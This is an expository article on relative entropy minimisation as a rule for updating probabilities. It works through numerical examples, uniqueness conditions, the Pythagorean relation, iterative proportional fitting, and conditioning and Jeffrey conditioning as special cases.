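# Relative entropy minimisation as a rule of inference, and how far it is invariant under redescription

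## What does it mean to choose the distribution closest to a prior?

Relative entropy minimisation is a rule for forming and revising probabilities. It applies when someone starts with one assignment of probabilities and then has to meet a condition that the assignment may violate, such as "the probability of rain is at least 0.7". Usually many assignments meet the condition. The rule selects the one that departs least from the starting assignment, as measured by relative entropy, a quantity from statistics and information theory. Physicists, statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have all used the rule, under a confusing number of names, including minimum cross-entropy, minimum discrimination information, the principle of minimum information and maximum relative entropy (the same procedure with the sign of the quantity reversed). Much of the dispute about the rule concerns whether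 its answers depend on how someone describes the situation.

### States, distributions and constraints

The *state space* is the set of mutually exclusive possibilities, called *states*, that a description distinguishes. If someone is about to draw an object from a bag, the states might be red, blue and green. An *event* is any set of states, so "not red" is the event that contains blue and green. A *distribution* gives each state a probability between 0 and 1, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its states. The *prior* is the distribution that a person holds, or assumes, before imposing a new condition.

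Somebody has to choose the list. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* (2004), by the computer scientists Halpern and Koller, starts from the observation that any reasoning about the world attends to some details and ignores others; the state space records the distinctions the reasoner has kept. Someone who cares only whether the object is red needs two states for the same bag. The state spaces below are finite unless described as infinite.

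The familiar way to change a distribution is *conditioning*. A person who learns that an event is true sets the probability of every state outside it to zero and rescales the rest in proportion. If the prior is 0.5 for red, 0.3 for blue and 0.2 for green, a person who learns that the object is not red moves to 0.6 for blue and 0.4 for green. Blue remains one and a half times as probable as green.

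Conditioning needs an event that the person now takes to be certain, but a lot of information does not come in that form. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.7 or more has not said that it will rain. Information like this is a *constraint*, a condition on the probabilities themselves. We can represent a constraint by the set of all distributions that satisfy it. For example, "Red has probability 0.2" stands for every distribution with 0.2 on red and the remaining 0.8 divided between blue and green in any way. To impose two constraints together, we keep only the distributions in both sets. If the constraints contradict each other, no distribution remains.

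With three states, each distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty of red, blue and green. The distributions that satisfy the constraint "red has probability 0.2" form a line segment parallel to the side opposite the red corner. Those that satisfy "red has probability at least 0.2" form the region from that segment to the red corner.

Constraints come in several forms. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, lists certainty of a proposition, fixed probabilities for each of several exclusive alternatives, a fixed conditional probability, fixed odds between two propositions, and a fixed expected value of a numerical quantity. He treats the last as the general case, because the other four can each be rewritten as a fixed expected value. He does not list inequalities, which Halpern and Koller take as basic.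 Their basic constraint is that an event has at least a given probability, and certainty is the special case in which that probability is 1.

### Relative entropy

Let q be the prior and p a candidate for the new distribution. The relative entropy of p to q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ), summed over all states x.

Relative entropy is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is a state's new probability and q(x) its prior probability. The logarithm is positive for states that have gained probability, negative for states that have lost some and zero for states whose probability is unchanged. A state with p(x) = 0 contributes nothing, but a state with q(x) = 0 and p(x) above zero makes the relative entropy infinite. So minimising relative entropy never gives positive probability to a state whose prior probability is zero, as long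 as some permitted distribution gives all such states zero probability.

The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Many computer scientists use base 2, which gives values in bits, while the figures here all use natural logarithms. Switching between the two multiplies every value by the same constant, so the ranking of the candidates doesn't change.

We can treat p and q as rival hypotheses about the bag. If a draw turns out to be x, the logarithm of p(x)/q(x) measures the evidence it provides for p over q. Relative entropy is the average evidence per draw in favour of p when p is correct. Telling the hypotheses apart usually takes only a few draws when relative entropy is large, but may take thousands when it is tiny.

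Relative entropy is never negative. This follows from the fact that the natural logarithm of a positive number r is at most r − 1, with equality only when r = 1. Substituting r = q(x)/p(x) for each state with positive p(x), multiplying by p(x) and summing turns the left side into −D(p‖q) and the right side into the sum of q over those states minus the sum of p, which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. Hence D(p‖q) is at least zero, and it equals zero only when p and q agree on every state. So if the prior already satisfies the constraint, it is the only minimiser, and the rule leaves it unchanged.

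Relative entropy is not symmetric, so the meaning of "closest" depends on the order of the arguments. The rule puts the new distribution first and the prior second. For example, if q is a fair coin and p is a coin certain to land heads, D(p‖q) is ln 2, about 0.693, but D(q‖p) is infinite because q gives tails a probability of one half and p gives it zero. Relative entropy also violates the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour never be shorter than the direct route. Halpern and Koller accordingly put "distance" in quotation marks.

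### The rule and an example

Given a prior and a constraint, the rule is to adopt the distribution that satisfies the constraint and has the least relative entropy to the prior. Finding that distribution generally takes some calculus, and for some constraints it does not exist or is not unique, but a small case needs only arithmetic.

Return to the prior of 0.5 for red, 0.3 for blue and 0.2 for green. Suppose that a trusted colleague who has looked through the bag reports that one object in five is red, and mentions nothing else. The person now accepts the constraint that red has probability 0.2. Blue and green must share 0.8 where they used to share 0.5, and the report contains no hint about how. Here are some of the ways to divide it:

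| How blue and green share the 0.8 | Red | Blue | Green | Relative entropy to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In their old proportion, 3 to 2 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.193 |
| Each gains the same amount, 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.195 |
| Equally | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.209 |
| Blue takes the whole gain | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.233 |
| Green takes the whole gain | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.275 |

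The first row is the distribution the rule selects. Its relative entropy is the sum of −0.183 for red (0.2 times ln 0.4), 0.226 for blue (0.48 times ln 1.6) and 0.150 for green (0.32 times ln 1.6).

The table compares only five candidates, but we can prove that no other candidate does better by splitting the relative entropy of any candidate into two parts. The first part compares only the probabilities of red and not red, before and after. It is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.193 for every candidate, because the constraint fixes the new probabilities. The second part is 0.8 times the relative entropy between the new division of the non-red probability and the old one, which was 0.6 to blue and 0.4 to green. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the second part is smallest if and only if the old division is kept. For the equal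 split in the third row, the second part is 0.016, which is the difference between 0.193 and 0.209.

The answer also matches what conditioning would give inside the event "not red", where the person again assigns 0.6 to blue and 0.4 to green. Van Fraassen states the general result that when a constraint concerns only the total probabilities of certain blocks of states, the rule leaves the relative probabilities inside each block unchanged.

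The margins in the table are small. The second row comes very close to winning, and it does win if we measure by ordinary straight-line distance in the triangle. So "closest to the prior" has no definite meaning until we fix a measure of closeness, and choosing relative entropy over its competitors needs a separate argument.

### Where the rule came from

Relative entropy was defined before minimising it became a rule of inference. Claude Shannon published his measure of information in 1948, and Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, extended it to abstract probability spaces. They wanted to measure how well observations discriminate between two populations, which is why the older literature speaks of "information for discrimination". Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, recounts that the physicist Edwin Jaynes came across Shannon's work as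 a graduate student and ranked it with Paul Dirac's physics. In 1957 Jaynes proposed a general principle of inference, which was to choose, among the distributions that fit the available information, the one with the greatest Shannon entropy. This entropy is the sum of −p(x) ln p(x), and it is largest when all states are equally probable. Jaynes's principle amounts to minimising relative entropy with a uniform prior. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, describes it as an extension of the old principle of insufficient reason, which advises treating possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour one. Kullback's book *Information Theory and Statistics* (1959) then developed, as a statistical method, the minimisation of relative entropy to a fixed reference distribution, which need not be uniform.

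Philosophers came to the rule by asking how to revise beliefs when an observation makes nothing certain. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey described a glimpse of something by candlelight that changes a person's probabilities for its colour without making any colour certain. Conditioning does not apply there, so Jeffrey proposed a replacement for cases where experience fixes new probabilities for a set of exclusive alternatives. By 1980 Van Fraassen and P. M. Williams were both presenting relative entropy minimisation as the general principle behind conditioning and Jeffrey's rule. A year later Van Fraassen had grown less sure, and wrote that the principle needed more intuitive support than it had received.

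### Two uses

The philosophers' use and Jaynes's use have the same mathematics, but they answer different questions.

One use of the rule is to revise opinions a person already holds. The prior is what the person actually thinks, experience imposes a constraint, and the rule gives the new opinions. Van Fraassen says this use is attractive because it forbids jumping to "unwarranted conclusions" when accommodating new experience, but adds that this justification holds only to the extent that relative entropy measures information. The physicists Caticha and Giffin (2006) defend the rule on similar grounds in *Updating Probabilities*. They define information as whatever constrains a person's beliefs, and argue that because what a person learned earlier is valuable, only the beliefs that the new evidence bears on should change. In the bag example, the colleague's report bore on red, so the ratio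 of blue to green did not change.

The other question is what to conclude from a set of probabilistic statements when there are no earlier opinions to revise. Someone building a reasoning program, for instance, may want it to answer questions that the statements do not settle. The cautious policy is *entailment*, which means accepting only the conclusions that hold in every distribution satisfying the statements. This is safe but often uninformative. Halpern and Koller give the example of a single statement that a bird flies with probability at least 0.9. Entailment yields nothing about red birds, since every red bird could be among the exceptions. To conclude more, the program needs what they call an *inference procedure*, a rule that takes the set of distributions allowed by the statements and returns a non-empty subset of it. The program then accepts whatever holds throughout the subset,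 so a smaller subset allows stronger conclusions.

Relative entropy minimisation can serve as such a procedure, but it needs a prior, and in this second use a convention has to supply it, most often the uniform distribution, because nobody's opinions do. For the bag, given only that red has probability 0.2, the uniform prior leads to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the equal split that ranked only third for the person who began with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Caticha and Giffin distinguish assigning probabilities, which Jaynes designed his method to do, from updating them, for which they use relative entropy.

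Where the prior comes from matters when critics challenge the rule. A person revising their opinions can defend the prior as the opinions they already held. That defence isn't available for a program that starts from a uniform prior, so its designer has to explain why these particular states should count as equally probable.

In both uses the calculation runs over a list of states, and the situation does not determine how finely to divide them. One person may sort the contents of the bag into red and not red, another into red, blue and green. If two equally accurate descriptions of the same situation can lead the rule to different probabilities for the same event, then its answer depends partly on how the states are described, as well as on what is known about the bag.

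## How is the closest distribution found, and is there always exactly one?

In the bag example, the constraint fixed the total probability of a block of states, so the rule only had to rescale the probabilities within each block. Many constraints instead fix the expected value of a quantity that differs from state to state, such as the score on a die, and then the ratios between the probabilities of all the states may have to change.

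### Constraints on an expected value

Let f assign a number f(x) to each state x, and let the constraint require a distribution p to satisfy Σ p(x) f(x) = a, so that the expected value of f is a. Of the distributions that meet this constraint, we want the one with the least relative entropy to the prior q. For now, suppose that q gives every state positive probability.

The usual tool is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, applies to this problem in a set of lecture notes. Imagine shifting tiny amounts of probability between states so that the total stays at 1 and the expected value stays at a. At the minimum, no such shift can lower relative entropy. Now, a small increase in p(x) changes relative entropy at the rate ln(p(x)/q(x)) + 1, the total at the rate 1 and the expected value at the rate f(x). Every shift that leaves the total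 and the expected value alone will also leave relative entropy alone only if its rate is a constant plus a fixed multiple of f(x):

ln( p(x) / q(x) ) + 1 = μ + λ f(x), for every state x.

The numbers μ and λ are the multipliers. Solving for p(x), and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1 to get rid of μ, gives

p(x) = q(x) exp(λ f(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ q(x) exp(λ f(x)).

So the rule multiplies each prior probability by an exponential factor that depends only on the state's value of f, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. The only remaining unknown is λ, and setting it to zero returns the prior. As λ increases, probability moves towards states with high values of f and the expected value rises continuously, so exactly one λ produces each a strictly between the lowest and highest values of f. If there are several expected values to satisfy, each has its own multiplier,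 and the exponent becomes λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) and so on.

To test this on the bag, let f be 1 for red and 0 for the other colours, so its expected value is the probability of red, and let a be 0.2. With λ = ln 0.25, or about −1.386, the exponential factor is 0.25 for red and 1 for blue and green. The prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.125, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.625. Dividing by that total gives 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32, as before.

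Lagrange's condition by itself only identifies a point where small shifts make no difference, and such a point need not be a minimum. A short argument settles the matter. Call the exponential solution p*, and let p be any other distribution that satisfies the constraint. By the formula, ln(p*(x)/q(x)) equals λf(x) − ln Z. The average of this expression depends only on the expected value of f, which is a under both distributions, so it has the same average under p as under p*. Under p* that average is D(p*‖q). Next, write ln(p(x)/q(x)) as ln(p(x)/p*(x)) + ln(p*(x)/q(x)) and average under p:

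D(p‖q) = D(p‖p*) + D(p*‖q).

The term D(p‖p*) is positive unless p = p*, so every other candidate has a larger relative entropy to the prior than p* has.

### Jaynes's die

Jaynes posed the best-known example in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces it. Someone has tossed a die many times and tells us only that the average score was 4.5, whereas we would expect 3.5 from a fair die. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. Jaynes took 4.5 as the expected value for that toss, which is an additional assumption because the report only covers past tosses.

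The prior is uniform, and f(x) is the number of spots. Each face therefore gets a probability proportional to exp(λx), so each face is exp(λ) times as probable as the one before it. No formula gives λ directly, but a search finds it quickly. The expected score is 4.33 at λ = 0.3 and 4.77 at λ = 0.5, and it reaches the required 4.5 at about λ = 0.371, where exp(λ) is 1.449. The table compares the result with two other distributions that also have an expected score of 4.5.

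| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Relative entropy to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's answer | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 0.178 |
| Probabilities rising in equal steps | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 0.196 |
| Only 4 and 5, equally probable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.099 |

The rule avoids answers like the last row, which meets the constraint but gives four faces zero probability without any evidence that they are impossible. In general, if the prior and some permitted distribution both give a state positive probability, the rule's answer does too. This is because relative entropy falls infinitely steeply as a state's probability rises from zero, so a permitted distribution with an unnecessary zero always has another close to it with lower relative entropy.

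Some constraints force some probabilities to be zero. If the expected score has to be 6, the only permitted distribution gives the six probability 1. No finite λ produces this distribution, but the exponential solutions approach it as λ grows. Csiszár and Shields (2004) show in *Information Theory and Statistics* that, for expected-value constraints in general, the closest distribution either has the exponential form or is a limit of distributions that have it.

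### Splitting relative entropy by groups

When a constraint concerns whole groups of states, we can skip the search for λ by splitting relative entropy in two, as we did for the bag. The split works for any grouping. Sort the states into groups that don't overlap, such as red and not red. Write P(G) and Q(G) for the new and prior probabilities of a group G, and p(x|G) and q(x|G) for the probabilities of a state given that group. Then

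D(p‖q) = Σ P(G) ln( P(G) / Q(G) ) + Σ P(G) D( p(·|G) ‖ q(·|G) ), with both sums over the groups.

The first sum is the relative entropy between the groups, which doesn't depend on how probability is distributed within each group. The second is the average relative entropy within the groups, weighted by the new group probabilities.

The proof splits a logarithm into two terms. For any state x in group G, p(x) = P(G) p(x|G) and q(x) = Q(G) q(x|G), so ln(p(x)/q(x)) = ln(P(G)/Q(G)) + ln(p(x|G)/q(x|G)). The relative entropy is the average of this sum over all states, weighted by the new probabilities p(x). The first term is the same for every state in G, so together those states contribute P(G) ln(P(G)/Q(G)) to the average. The second term contributes P(G) times the relative entropy within G.

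The candidate that gave blue the whole gain has probabilities of 0.2 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green. The relative entropy between the groups is 0.193, as it was for every candidate. Within "not red", the candidate divides the probability 0.75 to 0.25, where the prior divided it 0.6 to 0.4. The relative entropy of that change is 0.75 ln(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.4) = 0.050, which adds 0.040 when weighted by 0.8. Red is a group of one state, so it adds nothing. The total of 0.233 agrees with the direct calculation. The weight has to be the new probability of "not red", because the old one, 0.5, would give a total of 0.218.

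Merging states can never increase relative entropy, because it removes a sum that is never negative. The argument from the bag example also applies whenever a constraint fixes the probability of every group and nothing else. In that case the closest distribution keeps the prior's proportions inside each group, so we find it by multiplying each prior probability in a group G by P(G)/Q(G).

### When there is exactly one answer

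Nothing so far guarantees that an arbitrary constraint has a closest distribution. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, proved that it has exactly one if the set of permitted distributions meets three conditions:

- The set is *convex*: it contains every mixture of any two of its members.
- It is *closed*: if distributions in the set get closer and closer to some limit, the limit is in the set too.
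- It contains at least one distribution at finite relative entropy from the prior.

Closedness and the finite member secure existence, and convexity secures uniqueness. To see how convexity does it, suppose that two different distributions p₁ and p₂ tie for closest. Let m be their midpoint, which gives each state the average of its two probabilities. Csiszár uses the identity

D(p₁‖q) + D(p₂‖q) = 2 D(m‖q) + D(p₁‖m) + D(p₂‖m).

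Since the last two terms are positive, m is closer to the prior than the two distributions assumed to be tied for closest. The permitted set is convex, so it contains m, and no such tie is possible.

Expected-value constraints meet the first two conditions, as do "at least" and "at most" inequalities. A fixed conditional probability also qualifies, because "the probability of A given B is 0.3" amounts to requiring that the probability of A-and-B be 0.3 times the probability of B.

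A strict inequality can make the set of permitted distributions fail to be closed. Halpern and Koller give the example of two states, a uniform prior, and the constraint that one state has probability less than 1/2. The prior just misses the constraint, and permitted probabilities such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 get ever closer to it, so no permitted distribution is the closest. Changing the constraint to "at most 1/2" makes the prior the answer. The strict constraint "less than 2/3" causes no trouble, because it already permits the prior.

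Halpern and Koller also show that two constraints can each have a closest distribution even when their combination has none. The prior is again uniform on two states. One constraint requires the first state to have probability either exactly 1/2 or more than 3/4, and the other requires it to have probability at least 2/3. The closest distribution gives the first state probability 1/2 under the first constraint and 2/3 under the second. Together the constraints allow only probabilities above 3/4, and there is no closest distribution because that range has no lowest value.

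Ties can arise when the set of distributions allowed by the constraint is not convex. If the prior over two states is uniform and the first state must have probability at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, then 1/4 and 3/4 tie for the minimum relative entropy, 0.131. Their midpoint is the prior, which has relative entropy 0 but violates the constraint. An inference procedure may return several distributions, so it can handle ties, but the rule does not select one for a person who wants a single new opinion.

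A more ordinary constraint can have the same defect. Suppose that someone thinks rain in two neighbouring towns nearly always goes together. They assign 0.45 to rain in both, 0.45 to rain in neither, and 0.05 to rain in each town alone. Then they learn only that the weather in the two towns is independent. Mixing two distributions that satisfy this constraint usually produces one that doesn't, so the permitted set is not convex. Two permitted distributions are tied as the closest to the prior, at a relative entropy of 0.498. One raises the chance of rain to 3/4 in both towns, and the other lowers it to 1/4 in both. The obvious choice, which keeps the chance of rain at 1/2 in each town and so gives all four states 0.25, is slightly further away, at 0.511. The prior and the new information are both symmetrical between rain and no rain, but neither of the closest distributions is.

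The finite-member condition fails when the constraint requires something the prior rules out. If the prior gives green probability zero and the constraint requires at least 0.1, every permitted distribution is infinitely far from the prior, so the rule cannot rank them. When the rule does give an answer, it leaves any state with zero prior probability at zero, so no later constraint can raise its probability. Someone who accepts that a bag contains no red objects and then hears that one in five is red has to revise the prior itself.

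On an infinite state space, there may also be no closest distribution when the constraint only fixes an expected value. Suppose the prior on the positive integers gives each n a probability proportional to 1/n³. Its expected value is about 1.37, and we require 5. We can reach 5 by moving a small amount of probability to a large number, and the larger the number, the less probability we need to move. The relative entropy can therefore be as close to zero as we like, but only the prior has relative entropy zero, and its expected value is wrong, so no permitted distribution is closest. Csiszár's guarantee does cover expected values when the quantity is bounded, because the permitted set is then closed.

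### The Pythagorean relation

The equation that proved the exponential solution best, D(p‖q) = D(p‖p*) + D(p*‖q), resembles Pythagoras's theorem. The shortest line from a point to a flat plane meets the plane at a right angle, so the squared distance from the point to any other place on the plane is the squared length of that line plus the squared distance from its foot to that place. Csiszár treats relative entropy as the counterpart of squared distance, the prior q as the point, and the distributions p that satisfy an expected-value constraint as the plane. The closest distribution p* is then the foot of the perpendicular.

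For the die, the distribution that puts 0.5 on 4 and 0.5 on 5 has a relative entropy of 1.0986 to the uniform prior. This is the sum of its relative entropy to the rule's answer, 0.9204, and the relative entropy of that answer to the prior, 0.1782. Every distribution with an expected score of 4.5 has a relative entropy to the prior of at least 0.1782, so the 0.9204 is the excess over the minimum.

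For a closed convex set that is not flat in this sense, such as one defined by an inequality, D(p‖q) is at least the sum of the other two terms, rather than always equal to it. Tulsiani's example has two states, a prior of 3/4 on the first, and the constraint that the first has probability at most 1/2. The closest distribution gives the first state probability 1/2. A candidate that gives it 1/4 has relative entropy 0.549 to the prior, while the other two terms sum to 0.275.

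The exact equation lets us impose constraints in stages without changing the result. Suppose we start from the prior q, impose a linear constraint, meaning one or more fixed expected values, and get p*. Then we impose a narrower constraint, whose permitted distributions all satisfy the original one. For every permitted distribution p, D(p‖q) exceeds D(p‖p*) by the same amount, D(p*‖q). So the permitted distribution closest to p* is also the one closest to q.

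If we start with a uniform prior on the die and learn that an even score has probability 0.6, each even face gets 0.2 and each odd face 0.133. If we then also learn that a two has probability 0.1, with the even faces still at 0.6 in total, the four and the six share the remaining 0.5 and get 0.25 each. The odd faces stay at 0.133. Imposing both facts on the uniform prior at once gives the same numbers.

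Csiszár and Shields prove a related result for corrections. If one linear constraint fixes an expected value and a later one fixes the same expected value at a different number, the earlier constraint does not affect the final distribution, provided that it did not force any state's probability to zero. If the colleague with the bag phones back to say that three objects in ten are red, not one in five, the person's probabilities change from 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32 to 0.3, 0.42 and 0.28, the same result as updating directly from the prior with the corrected figure.

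With inequality constraints, updating in stages can give a different result from imposing all the constraints at once. Suppose someone considers red, blue and green equally probable and learns that red has probability at least 0.5. They move to 0.5 for red and 0.25 each for blue and green. Then they learn that blue has probability 0.1 and that the condition on red still holds. Red and green now share 0.9 in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives 0.6 for red and 0.3 for green. Imposing everything at once would have given 0.5 for red and 0.4 for green. The results differ even though the second set of constraints permits only distributions that the first permitted, because the first constraint was an inequality rather than a linear equation, so the exact Pythagorean equation for relative entropy did not apply.

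### When the order of constraints matters

The result about stages requires the later constraint to include the earlier one. Otherwise, the later step can undo the earlier one, and the final distribution then depends on the order of the steps.

Return to the two towns with a milder prior. In the table, the rows stand for rain or no rain in the first town and the columns for rain or no rain in the second:

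| | Rain in town 2 | No rain in town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in town 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No rain in town 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

One forecast puts the chance of rain in the first town at 0.8, so the first row must add up to 0.8. Another puts the chance of rain in the second town at 0.8, so the first column must too. Each constraint fixes the total probabilities of two groups, and the closest distribution is found by multiplying each group by the factor that gives it the required total. Imposing the row constraint multiplies the first row by 1.6 and the second by 0.4, and the first column then adds up to 0.68. Imposing the column constraint on the result raises the first column to 0.8 but also raises the first row to 0.853. In the reverse order, the row ends at 0.8 and the column at 0.853. The final probabilities therefore depend on which forecast is imposed first, and in each case they no longer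 match that forecast.

Imposing both constraints together gives 0.725 for rain in both towns, 0.075 for rain in each town alone and 0.125 for rain in neither. We can find this by continuing to alternate:

| Step | Both | Town 1 only | Town 2 only | Neither | First row | First column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Row | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
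| Column | 0.753 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Row | 0.706 | 0.094 | 0.064 | 0.136 | 0.800 | 0.770 |
| Column | 0.734 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.815 | 0.800 |
| Limit | 0.725 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Statisticians call this procedure *iterative proportional fitting*. Csiszár traces it to a 1940 paper by Deming and Stephan, who wanted to adjust a table of sampled frequencies to known row and column totals. He proved that on a finite state space it converges to the distribution closest to the starting table among those that satisfy all the constraints, as long as at least one of those distributions has finite relative entropy from the starting table. Earlier proofs had gaps or required a starting table with no zeros.

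The Pythagorean relation explains the convergence. The joint answer satisfies both the row and column constraints, so the relation applies to it at every step. Each step therefore reduces the joint answer's relative entropy to the current table by exactly the relative entropy of the new table to the old one. In the example, the joint answer's relative entropy starts at 0.243. The first row step removes 0.193 and the first column step removes 0.036, which leaves 0.014. The steps cannot remove more than 0.243 in total, so the amounts they remove must shrink towards zero. A table that both steps leave almost unchanged almost satisfies both constraints, and the limit satisfies them exactly.

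The same idea extends to expected values that don't correspond to groups. Csiszár and Shields describe *generalised iterative scaling*, a version that corrects for all the constraints in every pass. For the die, it starts from the uniform distribution, and the first pass multiplies the probability of a six by 1.4, the probability of a one by 0.6 and the others by factors in between. Repeated passes converge to the exponential solution without a search for λ.

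Defenders of the rule can reply that the dependence on order comes from a person misapplying it. If both forecasts are meant to hold, the permitted distributions are those that satisfy both, and the rule has a single answer for that set. Imposing the column constraint alone leaves the total for the first row free to change, so it does. This is correct if the forecast for the second town replaces an outdated one for the first, in which case 0.853 is the effect that news about one town has on opinions about its neighbour.

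This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it requires the person to remember the constraints as well as their current probabilities. After the first step the table has a row total of 0.8, but it does not show whether a forecast requires that total or it merely came out that way. Someone who keeps only the probabilities cannot tell which totals to preserve when the next forecast arrives. Conditioning does not require remembering past constraints, because once a person is certain of an event, every state outside it keeps probability zero. Conditioning on a second event therefore cannot undo the first, and the order makes no difference.

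## Which familiar rules of inference are special cases?

Conditioning is relative entropy minimisation under the constraint that some event has probability one. Jeffrey's rule, which handles observations that leave a person uncertain, is also a special case. Maximum entropy is the special case in which the prior is uniform. Applying relative entropy minimisation to a set of priors gives a family of inference procedures, the most cautious of which is entailment.

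### Conditioning

A person who learns that an event A is true accepts the constraint that A has probability 1. Suppose the prior q gives A positive probability. Every permitted distribution p gives zero to the states outside A, so only the states in A contribute to relative entropy. For those states, q(x) equals q(A) times q(x|A), where q(·|A) is the prior conditioned on A. Therefore

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / (q(A) q(x|A)) ) = −ln q(A) + D( p ‖ q(·|A) ).

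If the constraint is p(A) = 1, the relative entropy of p to the prior q is D(p‖q(·|A)) − ln q(A). The second term is the same for every permitted distribution, and the first is never negative and is zero only when p is q(·|A). So the permitted distribution closest to the prior is the prior conditioned on A.

The formula also gives the size of the change, measured as the relative entropy of the new distribution to the prior. When the person learns that the object from the bag is not red, an event with prior probability 0.5, the relative entropy is ln 2, or about 0.693. For an event with prior probability 0.01, it would be about 4.605.

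The rule gives no answer if A has prior probability zero. This matters in statistics, because an exact measurement of a continuous quantity usually has prior probability zero. Textbooks supply a separate formula for such cases, but it can give two answers for the same event. Suppose someone has independent standard normal priors for two quantities and learns that the quantities are equal. If we express this as "their difference is 0", the density of the common value x is proportional to exp(−x²), which is highest at 0. If we express it as "their ratio is 1", the density is proportional to |x| exp(−x²), which is zero at 0.

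Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, get a single answer by adding a measure of distance between states. They replace the requirement that the event is certain with a small bound ε on the expected squared distance from it, capped at some maximum, then apply the rule and let ε shrink to zero. At each stage the solution has the exponential form, with squared distance as f. Ordinary distance in the plane leads to exp(−x²), because the states near the event form a strip of constant width. A distance based on the ratio leads to the other answer, because the nearby states then form a wedge that narrows to nothing at the origin. The answer therefore still depends on the choice of distance, except when the event has positive probability, where the limit is always ordinary conditioning.

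### Jeffrey conditioning

A *partition* is a set of events, called *cells*, of which exactly one must be true, such as the possible colours in Jeffrey's candlelight example. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities* (a different work from Caticha and Giffin's, despite the title), define *Jeffrey conditioning* as follows. If the cells U₁, …, Uₙ receive new probabilities α₁, …, αₙ, the new probability of any event V is

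α₁ q(V|U₁) + … + αₙ q(V|Uₙ).

A cell can receive positive probability only if it already had some. Ordinary conditioning is the case where one of the α's equals 1.

The formula follows from splitting relative entropy by groups, with the cells as the groups. The constraint fixes only the probability of each cell, so the closest distribution keeps the prior's proportions inside each cell, as in the formula. When the colleague reported that one object in five was red, the update on the bag was Jeffrey conditioning on the partition into red and not red.

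The formula is most useful when the partition is evidence about something else. Suppose someone wonders whether it rained overnight and has these probabilities:

| | Lawn wet | Lawn dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| No rain | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.8 if the lawn is wet and 0.1 if it is dry. Someone looks through a misted window and raises their probability that the lawn is wet from 0.5 to 0.7. Jeffrey conditioning then gives rain a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, up from 0.45. If they had become certain that the lawn was wet, the probability of rain would have been 0.8.

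According to Kostecki (2014), in *Lüders' and quantum Jeffrey's rules as entropic projections*, Williams was the first to derive both conditioning and Jeffrey's formula by minimising relative entropy under constraints. Recent interest comes largely from physicists who want a quantum counterpart of Bayes' rule and start from the classical result. Bai, Buscemi and Scarani (2024), in *Quantum Bayes' rule and Petz transpose map from the minimum change principle*, consider an unobserved variable, such as rain, and an observed one, such as the state of the lawn. They look for the joint distribution that gives the observed variable its new probabilities while changing the old joint distribution as little as possible. Minimising relative entropy gives Jeffrey's formula, and so does minimising several other measures of change they list, including other f-divergences, which are built from ratios of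 probabilities.

Competing measures also give Jeffrey's rule, which weakens any argument for relative entropy based on its agreement with that rule. The rule does exclude some measures, such as straight-line distance, which would have divided the gain equally between blue and green in the bag.

Liu and Wilde (2026), in *Unifying quantum measurement constructions via a relative-entropy minimum change principle*, use only relative entropy and put the new distribution first, as the rule does. In the classical case they find that the minimum relative entropy equals the relative entropy of the observed probabilities of the evidence to the predicted ones. For the lawn that is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082. Like Bai and his co-authors, they also find that the best conditional probabilities are the same whatever the observed probabilities are. If a clearer look raised the probability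 of a wet lawn to 0.9, the conditional probabilities would still be 0.8 and 0.1, and the probability of rain would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

### A different minimisation with the same formula

Jeffrey's formula also appears in a result that is easy to confuse with the one above. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, study how to use a record of many observations to estimate how often each hidden cause occurs. They give a shorter proof of Bart Jacobs's theorem that Jeffrey's update never increases the relative entropy of the observed frequencies to the predicted ones. Their proof identifies the update with a step of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard method for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is hidden.

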